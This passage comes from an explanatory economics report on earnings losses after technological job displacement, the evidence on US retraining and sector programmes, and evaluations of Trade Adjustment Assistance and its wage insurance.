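3. Match each occupation's increase to people in the government's Displaced Workers Survey, which records their occupation and pay before and after they lost their jobs.

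The job adverts show changes within an occupation that its title would hide. In 2017, for example, employers often wanted advertising and marketing managers to know products such as Salesforce or Google Analytics, which adverts had rarely mentioned in 2010. This example comes from an early version of the study, in Braxton's *Essays on Macroeconomics and Labor Economics* (2020).

Displaced workers took larger pay cuts when their occupation's software requirements had changed more. Braxton divided them into five equal groups by the size of that change. Pay fell by about 2 percent in the group with the least change and by nearly 15 percent in the group with the most. Within the group with the most change, workers who found a job in the same occupation lost just over 3 percent, while those who changed occupation lost nearly 19 percent.

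Braxton and Taska's *Online Appendix* (2022) explains the pattern with a simple model. An occupation adopts a new technology, and the jobs that employers create from then on require more skill and pay more. Workers who fall short of the new standard can keep their existing jobs, but if they lose them they can't get another in the same occupation and have to take a lower-paid one. The average displaced worker from the occupation loses money if

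π > γ / (η + γ)

- π is the share of the occupation's workers who do not meet the new standard.
- γ is the proportion by which the upgraded jobs pay more than the old ones.
- η is the proportion by which the fallback occupation pays less than the old jobs.

If the upgraded jobs pay 5 percent more and the fallback pays 25 percent less, the losses outweigh the gains once more than one in six workers (0.05/0.30) end up in the fallback.

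The evidence fits this account fairly well. A one-standard-deviation increase in technological change, a typical difference between occupations, raised the chance of moving to a lower-paid occupation by 14.6 percentage points, compared with an average of 33.6 percent. Technological change did not make people more likely to lose their jobs, nor did it keep them out of work longer. The effect on pay was about the same for people who found work within seven weeks as for those who took longer, which suggests workers' skills had fallen behind before the layoff. The effect was also similar across age and education levels.

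The occupations that changed most involved a lot of mental work and employed many graduates. Their share of employment did not shrink, and their average pay grew faster than in other occupations. People who lose their jobs can therefore do badly even when their occupation is doing well. Braxton and Taska found a smaller effect in the same direction in data from newspaper adverts between 1982 and 2000, so the pattern is not confined to recent software.

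Braxton and Taska conclude that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. Comparing occupations isn't enough to produce this figure, which also depends on an assumption about how much people would lose if technology didn't change. In the early version, Braxton modelled the whole labour market and found that removing technological change cut the average loss by about half. In the model, the other half came from losing skills specific to the old occupation.

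The 45 percent applies to a smaller loss than the one in Washington. Braxton's survey sample covers only people who had found work again, and many of them had not held their old jobs for long. Their weekly earnings about two years after the layoff were 6.5 percent lower than before it. We also can't add the 45 percent to the Washington figures. The Washington records do not include occupations, so earnings lost to outdated skills would already be counted there as part of a lost match or a direct effect.

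### Workers who kept their jobs

Layoff studies cover only people who lost their jobs. Researchers who study everyone in an occupation or firm affected by a new technology, including people who kept their jobs or moved to better ones, find much smaller average losses.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, measured each occupation's exposure to new technology by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of the occupation's tasks. They focused on breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. They linked this measure to Social Security earnings records starting in the early 1980s. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the average worker's earnings fell by about 2 percent over the next five years. Workers with and without a college degree lost about the same.

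The best-paid workers in an occupation lost more than 4 percent, about twice the average. Low-paid workers lost mainly because their jobs ended, but job loss explained only a modest part of the best-paid workers' losses. Kogan and colleagues interpret this to mean that highly paid workers have the most expertise in the old technology, so they have the most to lose when a new one replaces it. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, a later paper by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, distinguishes technologies that save labour from those that assist it. Labour-saving technologies reduced earnings growth and raised the risk of job loss for all kinds of workers. Labour-assisting technologies increased total employment in an occupation but still reduced the earnings growth of older and highly paid people already in it.

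The pattern was different in Sweden. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) followed workers whose occupations later shrank and found that they lost no more than 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013. The lowest earners in each occupation lost the most, up to 8 to 11 percent. Lower-paid workers may be the first to go when an occupation shrinks, whereas the technologies in the American patents often changed occupations that survived.

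In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2022) studied Dutch firms that made large investments in automation. Over five years, people already working there lost about a tenth of one year's pay in total. They worked fewer days, but their daily wages hardly changed. Older and longer-serving workers bore more of the loss.

These averages can hide serious harm to a few people. If one worker in ten loses 20 percent and the others lose nothing, the average loss is 2 percent. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) shows this pattern among American telephone operators, whom AT&T replaced with mechanical switches over several decades. Later generations of young women found other work, and their overall employment did not fall. But ten years after the change, women who had been operators when it happened were more likely to be in lower-paid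 occupations or out of work.

### What training could repair

Training has the best chance of repairing losses that come from outdated skills. If an accountant can't get another accounting job because employers now want experience with particular software, a course in that software deals directly with the problem. Braxton's model supports this reasoning. When technology is changing, the best policy in the model pays 30 percent of the cost of retraining, but when it isn't, the best policy spends nothing on retraining and gives unemployed people money instead. But if technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings, a programme that undid all its effects would still leave more than half of the loss.

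The benefit of retraining also depends on how the new technology makes skills obsolete. Kogan and colleagues write that a technology may require different skills, which people can learn, or make specialist work routine, so that employers no longer pay extra for expertise. Their example of glass-blowing involves both. In the early twentieth century, machines for making glass sheets needed skilled operators but replaced skilled blowers, and by 1905 the wages of blowers and their assistants had fallen by 40 percent. Retraining might have turned some blowers into machine operators, but it couldn't have made hand-blown glass sheets valuable again.

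Sector programmes may raise trainees' pay in part by helping them get jobs with high-premium employers ahead of other workers. That will be harder in a recession, when, as the German evidence shows, displaced workers tend to end up at lower-paying firms. Long courses also usually delay a return to work. Time spent training isn't the same as time spent idle, but the new skills have to be worth more than the months of lost pay.

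Training can do little to restore a good job match or seniority once a worker has lost them. A new skill may improve the chance of a good match by giving someone more jobs to choose from, but finding one still takes time. Seniority builds up only with years in the new job. These two losses account for more than half of the earnings loss in Washington, although some of that may reflect outdated skills that the records can't identify. Money can compensate workers for both directly, whether or not they take a course.

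Many workers' skills seem to fall behind while they are still employed, so training before a layoff could prevent losses that are hard to reverse afterwards. That training would have to reach people who do not yet know they are at risk, including well-paid specialists in growing occupations. AI also makes it harder to choose what to teach them. If employers start asking accountants to use AI systems, the accountants can learn to use them. But if AI lets a beginner do work that used to take ten years' experience, accountants would have to move to another occupation to find skills worth learning, and most would start there as beginners.

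## What retraining programmes achieve

On average, offering someone a place on a US training programme raises their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. If that gain lasted for 20 years, it would offset about 15 percent of the earnings lost by a long-serving worker on $60,000 who loses a job when the economy is strong. A few programmes that train people for a particular industry have raised pay by five to ten times as much, but they choose their trainees carefully, and attempts to copy them have often failed. Most people in these studies had low incomes or were young, so the results are only a rough guide to what experienced workers would gain.

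### Separating the course from the people who take it

People who took a course might have earned more than non-trainees even without it, so the gap in their later pay is a misleading measure of what the course did. Economists call this the selection problem. The gap has two parts:

gap = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | trained] + (E[Y₀ | trained] − E[Y₀ | untrained])

- Y₁ is what someone earns after the course, and Y₀ is what the same person would earn without it.
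- E[… | trained] is the average among people who took the course, and E[… | untrained] is the average among people who did not.
- E[Y₁ − Y₀ | trained] is the effect of the course on the people who took it.
- The part in round brackets is the selection bias, meaning the difference in pay that would have existed without any course.

Suppose trainees later earn $40,000 and non-trainees $35,000. If the trainees would have earned $39,000 without training, the course added $1,000 to their pay, and the other $4,000 of the gap is selection bias.

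Comparing trainees' pay before and after the course causes a different error. Adults often enrol because they have just lost a job, so their pay is unusually low when they start and would have partly recovered without the course. Economists call this fall in pay the "Ashenfelter dip". *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) shows the dip at Per Scholas, a non-profit that teaches information technology to unemployed and low-paid adults. People who applied in New York in 2005 had earned about $13,800 the year before, and their earnings fell sharply in the year of the course. Earnings then recovered even among applicants who did not get a place. A before-and-after comparison would count that recovery as a benefit of training.

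A randomized trial avoids both errors because its lottery makes motivated people and people who have just lost a job about equally common in the treatment and control groups. Selection bias is then zero on average, so a lasting difference in pay can be attributed to the programme.

Most trials report the effect per person offered a place, because comparing only the people who turned up would reintroduce selection bias. If a quarter of those offered a place never start, a gain of $1,000 per person offered means about $1,333 per person trained. Because people in the comparison group can find courses elsewhere, a trial measures what a programme adds to the help already available, which may be less than the value of training to someone who would otherwise get none.

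Trials are expensive, and researchers have run them on fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 5,000 training programmes in the United States. For the rest, evaluators estimate what trainees would have earned without the training. The economist Robert LaLonde showed in 1986 that these estimates often differ from trial results. Chetty and colleagues repeated the test using tax records and 37 trials. LaLonde's method, which adjusts for factors such as age, family and the previous year's pay, was typically wrong by $4,485 a year. A machine-learning model that also used five years of work history, industry and neighbourhood was typically wrong by $1,717.

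Even the smaller error is larger than the $1,000 a year that an average programme adds. Researchers can use the model to distinguish an outstanding programme from an ordinary one, but not an ordinary one from one that does nothing. A single trial is often too imprecise for that as well, because chance differences between its two groups typically cause an error of about $2,100. To detect a small effect, researchers have to pool many trials.

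### The average programme

*An Evidence Review of Worker Retraining* (2026), by the independent researcher David Roodman and the economist Maxim Massenkoff, pooled 56 randomized US studies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, employs Massenkoff and published the review. For every 100 people offered a place, two or three more had a job than would have had one otherwise, and average earnings rose by roughly $1,000 a year. The training cost about $13,000 per person offered a place.

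Work Shift, a newsletter on education and work, reports slightly lower averages from the full review, about two percentage points and $800 a year. The two summaries may cover different years or different groups of programmes. The lower figures would strengthen the conclusion that the gains are small.

The typical course lasted six months and prepared people for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. Roodman and Massenkoff did not cover apprenticeships, community colleges or vocational courses in high schools.

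Anthropic says that the government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and that the programmes roughly break even overall. That result depends on the gains lasting. At a 5 percent discount rate, an extra $1,000 a year must last a little over 20 years to be worth $13,000.

Anthropic's products may displace workers, so it would benefit if people believed that retraining could solve the problem. But Roodman and Massenkoff doubt that current programmes could cope with large-scale displacement by AI, and they write that the effects "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". They used Claude to extract results from the 56 studies in their review, so their averages depend partly on how accurately it did so.

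Other researchers' reviews have found similar effects. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022) covers 40 programmes for unemployed people and finds that training raised their chance of getting a job by 2.6 percentage points on average. Shiferaw, Dolfin and Streke (2024) combine 191 evaluations of programmes for people with low incomes in the United States and Canada, and also find modest average effects.

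The two national trials of federal programmes fit this picture. The National JTPA Study used a lottery to decide which of about 20,000 applicants to 16 local agencies in the late 1980s would be offered services. Over the next 30 months, adult women offered services earned about $1,200 more than the comparison group, and adult men about $1,000 more. That is very roughly $1,000 a year in today's money. Young people gained nothing. The study covered JTPA's services for people with low incomes, but not its separate programme for displaced workers.

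The later trial, of WIA, did include displaced workers. From 2011 to 2013, researchers divided about 36,000 people at 28 local agencies into three groups. One group could use only basic services such as online job listings, another also received personal help from staff, and the last could get money for training as well. Personal help raised earnings, but after 30 months the people who could also get training money earned no more than those who received personal help without it. Some people in the other groups paid for courses in other ways, so the trial measured the value of WIA's training money more than that of training itself.

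Card, Kluve and Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of active labour market programmes from many countries and found that average effects were close to zero at first and grew over two or three years, especially for training. According to CBS News's summary of their findings, training programmes did more for women and the long-term unemployed than for older workers and young people. Programmes were also more likely to work in a recession, possibly because people give up less pay by studying when jobs are scarce.

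Large government programmes tend to do worse than small ones. VoxDev, a website on development economics, compares five trials of government vocational programmes that each trained at least 5,000 people in a year. The programmes raised employment by two percentage points or less, about half the average for vocational training. Work Shift reports that an evaluation of Job Corps, a large US programme for young people, found essentially no impact.

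### Displaced workers

Many people in the US trials had never had a well-paid job, so a course that led to steady work could raise their pay considerably. Long-tenured displaced workers have more pay to lose while they train. Six months out of work costs someone who could earn $50,400 a year about $25,000, compared with about $7,000 for someone who was earning $13,800, like the applicants to Per Scholas.

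Workforce Investment Act (WIA) records from two states suggest that training helps displaced workers less than other adults. Among people served through WIA's general fund for adults, those who got training earned clearly more over the next three years than similar participants who did not. Displaced workers, who had their own fund, did not see the same benefit. Training was not assigned by lottery, so selection may account for part of this difference, though only if it worked differently in the two groups.

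Many people who lose a job retrain without joining a government programme. In Ohio, nearly 88,000 people who had claimed unemployment insurance between 2004 and 2011 enrolled in public colleges after a layoff, compared with 27,000 who trained through the Workforce Investment Act (WIA). Researchers matched those who enrolled with similar unemployed people who did not. The students earned less than their matches for the first two years, but about 6 percent more after three to four years. Nearly all of this gain came from people who changed industry, particularly those who moved into health care.

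The Ohio result is more encouraging than the trials, and it comes from people who had lost jobs. It is also less certain, because matching can't account for everything that leads someone to go to college. The group included many people who had not held their old jobs for long. The benefit came from leaving their old industry, so it may be smaller for people who want to stay in their field.

### Sector programmes

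Sector programmes train people for industries that are short of staff and pay well without requiring a four-year degree, such as health care or information technology. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes a model in which employers help write the course. Trainees get referrals to those employers, coaching, help with personal problems that could make them drop out, and sometimes support after they start work.

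Most providers screen applicants. They often require reading and maths at the level of a 15-year-old, and they turn away people who seem unlikely to be reliable at work. Screening protects their relationship with employers, who would stop hiring graduates if the first few did badly. The four providers in the WorkAdvance trial accepted only about one applicant in five.

The lottery takes place after screening, so the people who miss out have also passed the tests. Screening therefore doesn't bias the trial results. But the results apply only to people who would pass, and the same course might not help those the provider rejected.

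The best-known programmes have had these results.

| Programme | Trainees and course | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Disadvantaged young adults, with about five months of classes and a six-month internship | $9,627 more a year, two to five years after enrolling |
| Per Scholas | Unemployed and low-paid adults, with a 15-week IT course | $8,747 more a year, two to five years after enrolling |
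| Project QUEST | Community college students in San Antonio, many of them training for health care | Higher earnings up to 11 years later |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults, with four providers using the same model | Large gains at Per Scholas, weaker results at two providers and none at the other |

The figures for Year Up and Per Scholas come from Chetty and colleagues' analysis of trials that began in 2013 and 2005 respectively. Allowing for chance, the true gain was probably between about $7,900 and $11,400 a year at Year Up, and between $3,900 and $13,600 at Per Scholas. J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomized trials, also reports large gains from a review of nine sector programmes. The Japanese research institute RIETI's *Why is Sector-focused Training the Most Effective Reskilling Policy Initiative?* reports that Year Up's benefits are worth about 2.5 times its costs.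 RIETI attributes part of this success to teaching skills that many employers want. Individual companies hesitate to teach such skills because a trained worker can easily leave for a competitor.

Placing trainees in jobs may matter more than the course. Chetty and colleagues estimated Year Up's effects in 44 locations over 17 years, using tax records rather than random assignment. The curriculum was largely the same everywhere, but the gains varied widely. Earnings rose by about $3,000 a year where fewer than 31 percent of trainees went straight into full-time jobs in the target industry, and by about $10,200 where at least 80 percent did. Places with high placement rates may also have had stronger economies or better staff, which could explain some of the difference.

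A good sector programme seems to help people start a career that continues when they change employer. Only 10 percent of Year Up's trainees were still with their first employer five years after enrolling, and those who had left were earning $5,762 a year more than the model predicted they would have without the programme. This matters for displaced workers because those in Germany lost pay mainly by moving to employers that pay everyone less. Chetty and colleagues believe that, because the gains continue across employers, they might also last as technology changes. But the people they followed trained between 2007 and 2023, before AI could do much of the entry-level IT work that some of these courses prepare people for.

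Chetty and colleagues expect their method to help funders direct money to the best programmes. Chetty leads Opportunity Capital, which uses the method to invest in training programmes, so he has a stake in its accuracy.

### Why copies disappoint

Anthropic notes that attempts to replicate sector programmes have often failed. The Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, had impressive results in trials in the 1980s, but when the Labor Department paid for copies elsewhere, an evaluation found no lasting gains overall. VIDA, a programme in southern Texas modelled on Project QUEST, helped its students gain more college credits and qualifications, but three years later they were not earning significantly more than the comparison group.

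The dispute over Project QUEST is partly about whether such copies of the programme should count. The What Works Clearinghouse, a federal body that rates research on education, combined QUEST's results with those of VIDA and another Texas programme and found no effect on earnings. Brookings objects that the Clearinghouse looked only at results from the third, fifth and seventh years, ignored gains in the years between, and had not included the latest follow-up. Brookings also expects VIDA's graduates to earn more eventually, because college qualifications usually raise earnings. Even if that is right, Project QUEST took years to produce large gains, and a displaced worker with a mortgage may not be able to wait that long.

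Roodman and Massenkoff's explanation, as Work Shift reports it, is that providers need years to build relationships with employers and to learn which skills their region needs. The WorkAdvance results support this. Per Scholas, the most experienced provider, had the most consistent gains, and two providers new to sector training had better results for people who joined later. Year Up's estimated effect on annual earnings also grew, from about $5,200 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, but then fell to about $9,100 for the 2022 group. Between 2007 and 2022, the effect more than tripled in one city but didn't change in another.

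Luck probably also helps explain why copies of successful programmes do worse than the originals. Funders copy the programmes with the best trial results, and some of those results are good partly by chance, so a copy will tend to look worse even if it is equally well run. Chance is less likely to explain the good results of Year Up and Per Scholas, which have each done well in more than one trial.

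Sector programmes would also have to grow enormously to help with mass displacement. Chetty and colleagues' records from Year Up, Per Scholas and Project QUEST cover about 84,000 people outside the trials over 17 years, or around 5,000 a year. An average of 1.1 million long-tenured workers were displaced each year from 2023 to 2025. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* (2023) argues that providers could serve thousands more people if they had stable funding and offered shorter routes into jobs. But thousands more would still be a small fraction of those displaced, and shortening the courses might remove part of what makes them work.

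### Taking someone else's job

A trial can overstate how many jobs a retraining programme creates, because trainees may take jobs that other people would otherwise have got. Economists call this crowding out. Suppose a town has 50 openings for IT support staff and 100 equally suitable applicants, so each has an even chance. A programme trains 50 of them, and employers then hire all 50. In the trial, everyone with training gets a job and nobody without it does. But the town still has only 50 IT support jobs, and about 25 people in the comparison group would have had one if the programme had not run.

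Chetty and colleagues assume, as evaluators usually do, that training one person does not affect what another earns. That assumption is reasonable for a small programme in a large city, but it would probably be wrong if a government trained hundreds of thousands of people for the same few occupations.

Crépon and co-authors (2013) designed a trial in France to measure crowding out. It tested intensive help with finding a job, not training, for educated young people who had been unemployed for at least six months. The researchers used one lottery to set the share of eligible people who would get the help in each of 235 local areas, from none to all, and a second to choose the individuals. This let them compare people who did not get help in areas where many others did with people in areas where nobody did.

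After eight months, people who received help from the programme were more likely to have a stable job. But their advantage soon faded, and part of it came at the expense of people who had not received help. Overall, the programme had very little net benefit. Crowding out was worst where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with one another. If AI reduced the number of office jobs in a city, its displaced workers could face both conditions.

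More crowding out in recessions might partly explain Card, Kluve and Weber's finding that programmes work better then. Most of the studies they reviewed compared participants with non-participants, and the gap between them widens when participants take jobs that non-participants would otherwise have got.

Training can still create jobs. If a hospital can't find enough nurses, a newly trained nurse fills a post that would otherwise stay empty. Someone who moves from a shop to an IT job also leaves a vacancy in the shop. Sector programmes train people for industries with worker shortages, so they may crowd out fewer other workers, at least until the shortages end.

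### Comparing the gains with the losses

For a worker on $60,000, Davis and von Wachter's figures imply a total loss of $84,000 in present value after a layoff in good times and $168,000 after one in bad times. If training adds $1,000 a year for 20 years, beginning a year after the layoff, its present value at the same 5 percent discount rate is

PV = 1,000/1.05 + 1,000/1.05² + … + 1,000/1.05²⁰ ≈ $12,500

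The table applies the same calculation to other gains.

| Gain from training | Present value | Share of the $84,000 loss (%) | Share of the $168,000 loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year for 5 years | $4,300 | 5 | 3 |
| $800 a year for 20 years | $10,000 | 12 | 6 |
| $1,000 a year for 20 years | $12,500 | 15 | 7 |
| $3,000 a year in years 3 to 20 | $31,800 | 38 | 19 |
| $5,000 a year for 20 years | $62,300 | 74 | 37 |

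If the true loss is a quarter smaller, as some estimates suggest, an extra $1,000 a year for 20 years offsets 20 percent of it in good times. But assuming 20 years of gains is generous, because few trials follow people for more than a few years. The figures also exclude crowding out and rest on the assumption that displaced workers gain as much as the low-income people in most of the trials.

The $3,000 a year in the table is based on the Ohio college students and is 6 percent of the $50,400 that the displaced worker would earn in the fifth year after the layoff. College looks better than the average programme on this basis, but the calculation does not subtract fees or the pay students gave up in the first two years.

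The $5,000 a year is at the low end of what the best sector programmes achieve, and this worker would struggle to gain that much. A Per Scholas applicant who had been earning $13,800 could gain $8,747 a year by getting an ordinary entry-level IT job. The displaced worker already earns $50,400 in a lower-paid job, and would need the course to lead to one paying about $59,000 to gain as much. Work Shift reports that Roodman and Massenkoff similarly caution that these programmes are not meant for skilled professionals, who may need years of retraining to regain their old incomes.

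The average retraining course costs $13,000 and is worth about that much to a displaced worker. Giving the worker the $13,000 in cash would provide about the same benefit without months of study or the risk that the course fails. But training costs the government less overall, because the government recovers more than half of the money through taxes and lower benefits when trainees earn more. It would recover much less of a cash payment, which does not raise earnings. Either way, compensating the worker for most of what they have lost would take several times $13,000.

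## Trade Adjustment Assistance and wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was the US government's longest-running attempt to compensate people who lost their jobs to freer trade. Between 2009 and 2022 the programme spent about $27,000 on each participant, roughly twice the cost of an average retraining course. Economists disagree about how much TAA helped participants, and most people who lost jobs to imports never took part. The best evidence in its favour concerns wage insurance, a small part of the programme that topped up the pay of older workers who took lower-paid jobs.

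### Sixty years of expansion and cuts

The 1962 law required workers to show that increased imports, caused by a trade agreement, were the major reason they had lost their jobs. In the first six years or so, the Tariff Commission, which judged the claims, received 26 petitions and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969. Equitable Growth blames the early lack of approvals on Congress's tightening of the law's wording during negotiations, the commission's even stricter reading of it, and neglect by the Kennedy and Johnson White Houses.

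In 1973 Richard Nixon proposed phasing TAA out and giving all unemployed workers better benefits instead. Congress expanded it the next year, in the same act that gave presidents a faster way to get trade deals approved. The new law raised payments, loosened the eligibility test and required a decision within 60 days. The government approved 1.3 million workers for TAA between 1975 and 1981. Many of them may not have needed the help. *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Baicker and Rehavi, 2004) cites studies showing that recipients in the 1970s were more likely than other displaced workers to return to their old jobs, and did not stay out of work longer.

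In 1981 Congress cut the payments to the level of unemployment insurance and started them only after that insurance ran out. The Reagan administration also approved fewer than 15 percent of claims, compared with 81 percent in 1980. The table shows how sharply the programme grew and shrank. Its figures come from Baicker and Rehavi up to 2001 and from Hyman, Kovak and Leive's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) after that.

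| Year | Workers receiving help | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 62,000 | $79 million |
| 1980 | 532,000 | $1.6 billion |
| 1982 | 30,000 | $103 million |
| 2001 | 33,000 | about $360 million |
| 2010 | about 200,000 | under $1 billion |
| 2021 | 21,286 | $441 million |

Later expansions of TAA mostly came when a president needed votes for trade. In 1993, to help pass the North American Free Trade Agreement, Congress added workers whose plants moved to Canada or Mexico. In 2002 George W. Bush wanted the power to put trade deals to a yes-or-no vote, and in exchange Congress extended TAA to the suppliers and customers of affected firms, lengthened the payments and added a tax credit for health insurance. The largest expansion since the 1970s came in the 2009 stimulus law, which admitted service workers for the first time and paid trainees for up to two and a half years. Unions, which by the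 1970s were calling the programme "burial insurance", defended it but cared more about keeping the jobs.

The last full authorization of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) expired in June 2021. A narrower version ran for another year, and on 1 July 2022 the U.S. Department of Labor stopped investigating new petitions. Workers approved before that date keep a lifelong right to training, so states must keep the programme running even if nobody is using it. Annual funding fell from $466 million in 2023 to $47 million in 2026, and the department has requested $28.8 million for 2027, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. A House bill to revive TAA, introduced in March 2026 with 29 sponsors, all Democrats, was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026).

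### How a worker qualified

A worker could not simply apply for TAA after a layoff. The government first had to decide that trade had caused the job losses at the worker's plant. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, describes the process:

1. Within a year of the layoff, someone filed a petition with the Labor Department. It could be a group of three or more workers, the employer, a union or a state career centre.
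2. A supervisor in Washington gave the case to an investigator, who could demand confidential records from the company.
3. The investigator looked for one of three causes. Imports had cut the firm's sales, the firm had moved production abroad, or (from 2002) it was a supplier or customer of a firm that met one of the other two tests.
4. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone laid off from that plant could claim, from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision.
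5. Each worker then went to a local career centre and usually had to enrol in training to receive payments beyond ordinary unemployment insurance.

From 2001 to 2016, the typical recipient of Trade Adjustment Assistance got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment payments, for up to three years.

Investigators usually decided within 60 days after a petition was filed, but a worker might wait months for someone to file one, then longer to hear about the result and find a course. Equitable Growth reports that workers often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help. The U.S. Department of Labor says that people who started training sooner were more likely to finish it and find work. Waiting probably also lowered workers' later pay, since displaced workers in Germany tended to earn less in their next job the longer they were out of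 work.

A factory might lose sales to imports in the same year that it installed new machines, and Hyman and colleagues note that investigators applying the test needed considerable discretion to tell the effects apart. Investigators approved about 61 percent of petitions over the life of the programme. An official deciding whether AI had caused a layoff would face a similar problem, probably with less evidence.

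### Two evaluations with opposite results

Researchers could not test TAA with a lottery, because the law entitled every approved worker to benefits. Even the Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which calls the programme ineffective and costly, accepts that evaluators had to use weaker methods.

The Labor Department commissioned the largest evaluation, led by the research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants in 26 states who lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006 with unemployment insurance claimants who had similar characteristics and lived in similar areas but did not qualify for TAA. About 66 percent of participants received training, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group. Participants spent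 an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the comparison group.

In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants still earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group, although they worked about the same number of weeks. Only 37 percent of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it.

Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, added up these effects and the programme's costs over the four years and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants themselves lost $26,837, mainly in pay, and everyone else lost $26,965, just over half of it in programme costs. Participants would come out ahead only if they earned at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. The calculation leaves out any help TAA gave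 in passing trade agreements. Dolfin and Schochet think even a modest contribution of that kind would outweigh the costs.

Hyman took a different approach, using the fact that some investigators approved many more petitions than others. If two similar groups of workers differ only in which investigator happened to get their case, a gap in their later earnings must come from the higher chance of approval. In its simplest form, the calculation is

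β = (Y_L − Y_S) / (A_L − A_S)

- β is the gain in yearly earnings from having a petition approved.
- Y_L and Y_S are the average later earnings of workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators.
- A_L and A_S are the shares of those workers whose petitions succeeded.

In Hyman's data, an investigator who approved 10 percentage points more of their other cases was 6 points more likely to approve a given petition. Suppose workers who got the more lenient investigator later earned $300 a year more on average. Only 6 in 100 of them were approved because of that investigator, so the gain per approval would be $300 / 0.06, or $5,000 a year.

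The method works only if supervisors did not send particular kinds of workers to lenient investigators. Supervisors assigned cases mainly by workload, but also by experience with an industry, so Hyman compared workers within the same industry and adjusted for the investigators' experience. Workers' characteristics before the layoff then barely predicted which investigator they got.

Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in Census records. In the ten years after the decision on their petitions, approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers whose petitions were denied, even though they gave up roughly $10,000 in pay while training. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suspects that the shorter courses taught skills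 that soon went out of date. After accounting for the economic harm of taxes, he estimated that the public money returned between 0 and 9.1 percent a year.

### Why the two studies disagree

Selection probably explains much of the difference. People may enrol in a long course because they already know that nobody nearby will hire them, and matching can't account for that. When Dolfin and Schochet compared participants with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, who had also struggled to find work, the loss to society fell to $27,494. Hyman's estimate also depended heavily on the method. A simple comparison suggested that approval led to a loss of $964 a year, and he found a large gain only when he used the differences between investigators.

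The official study's timing was also unlucky, because its trainees finished their courses and looked for work in the depths of the 2008 recession, while many in the comparison group had found jobs before it began. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011, so they also cover better years.

The official study's shorter follow-up explains less of the difference between its results and Hyman's than we might expect. Four years is too short to measure the full return on a two-year course, as Dolfin and Schochet acknowledge. But the gains in Hyman's study began soon after training ended, so similar gains in the official study should have been visible by the fourth year.

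Hyman's method deals with selection better, but his estimate may be too high. He cites evidence that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took up the benefits. If that was true of his sample and only those workers gained, each would have gained about $110,000 to $200,000 over ten years, or $11,000 to $20,000 a year. They had earned about $27,000 a year before their layoffs. The annual gain would be larger than at Year Up, one of the best sector programmes. Hyman takes low take-up to mean that each participant benefited more than his estimate shows. It could also mean that the estimate is partly due to chance or a remaining difference between the groups.

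His results also apply most directly to borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered, and he left out anyone who had earned more than $50,000 a year. On balance, the evidence suggests that TAA raised the later earnings of some low-paid factory workers by an uncertain amount, but it provides little information about managers or engineers.

### Topping up a lower wage

TAA's wage insurance paid half the difference between a worker's old wage and a lower new one. If the old wage was w₀ and the new one was w, the yearly payment was

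S = ½ × (w₀ − w)

TAA's wage insurance replaced half of a worker's lost pay, so someone who went from $50,000 to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Unlike the rest of TAA, it did not require training. Recipients had to be at least 50 and earn no more than $50,000 in the new job, and they could receive at most $10,000 over two years. A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $50,400 would have received nothing because the new job paid too much. Even the $10,000 maximum is about 12 percent of that worker's estimated $84,000 loss after a layoff in a strong economy.

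Congress needed three attempts to create a version of wage insurance that people used. It authorized a trial in 1988, but apparently no state ran one. The 2002 pilot required workers to find a new job within 26 weeks, and few claimed the benefit. The permanent version, which began in 2009, dropped that deadline.

Hyman and colleagues studied the permanent version with a regression discontinuity design, comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The two groups should be almost identical apart from their access to wage insurance, so a jump in employment or pay at that age is evidence of its effect.

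There was one complication. It also becomes easier to get disability insurance at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The researchers therefore looked at workers whose firms' petitions had failed, who faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance, and subtracted one jump from the other:

effect = J_approved − J_denied

- J_approved is the jump at age 50 among workers whose petitions succeeded.
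- J_denied is the jump at age 50 among workers whose petitions failed.

Two years after the layoff, the share of people in work rose by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 in the approved group and fell by 7.7 points in the denied group. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference, about 16.5 points.

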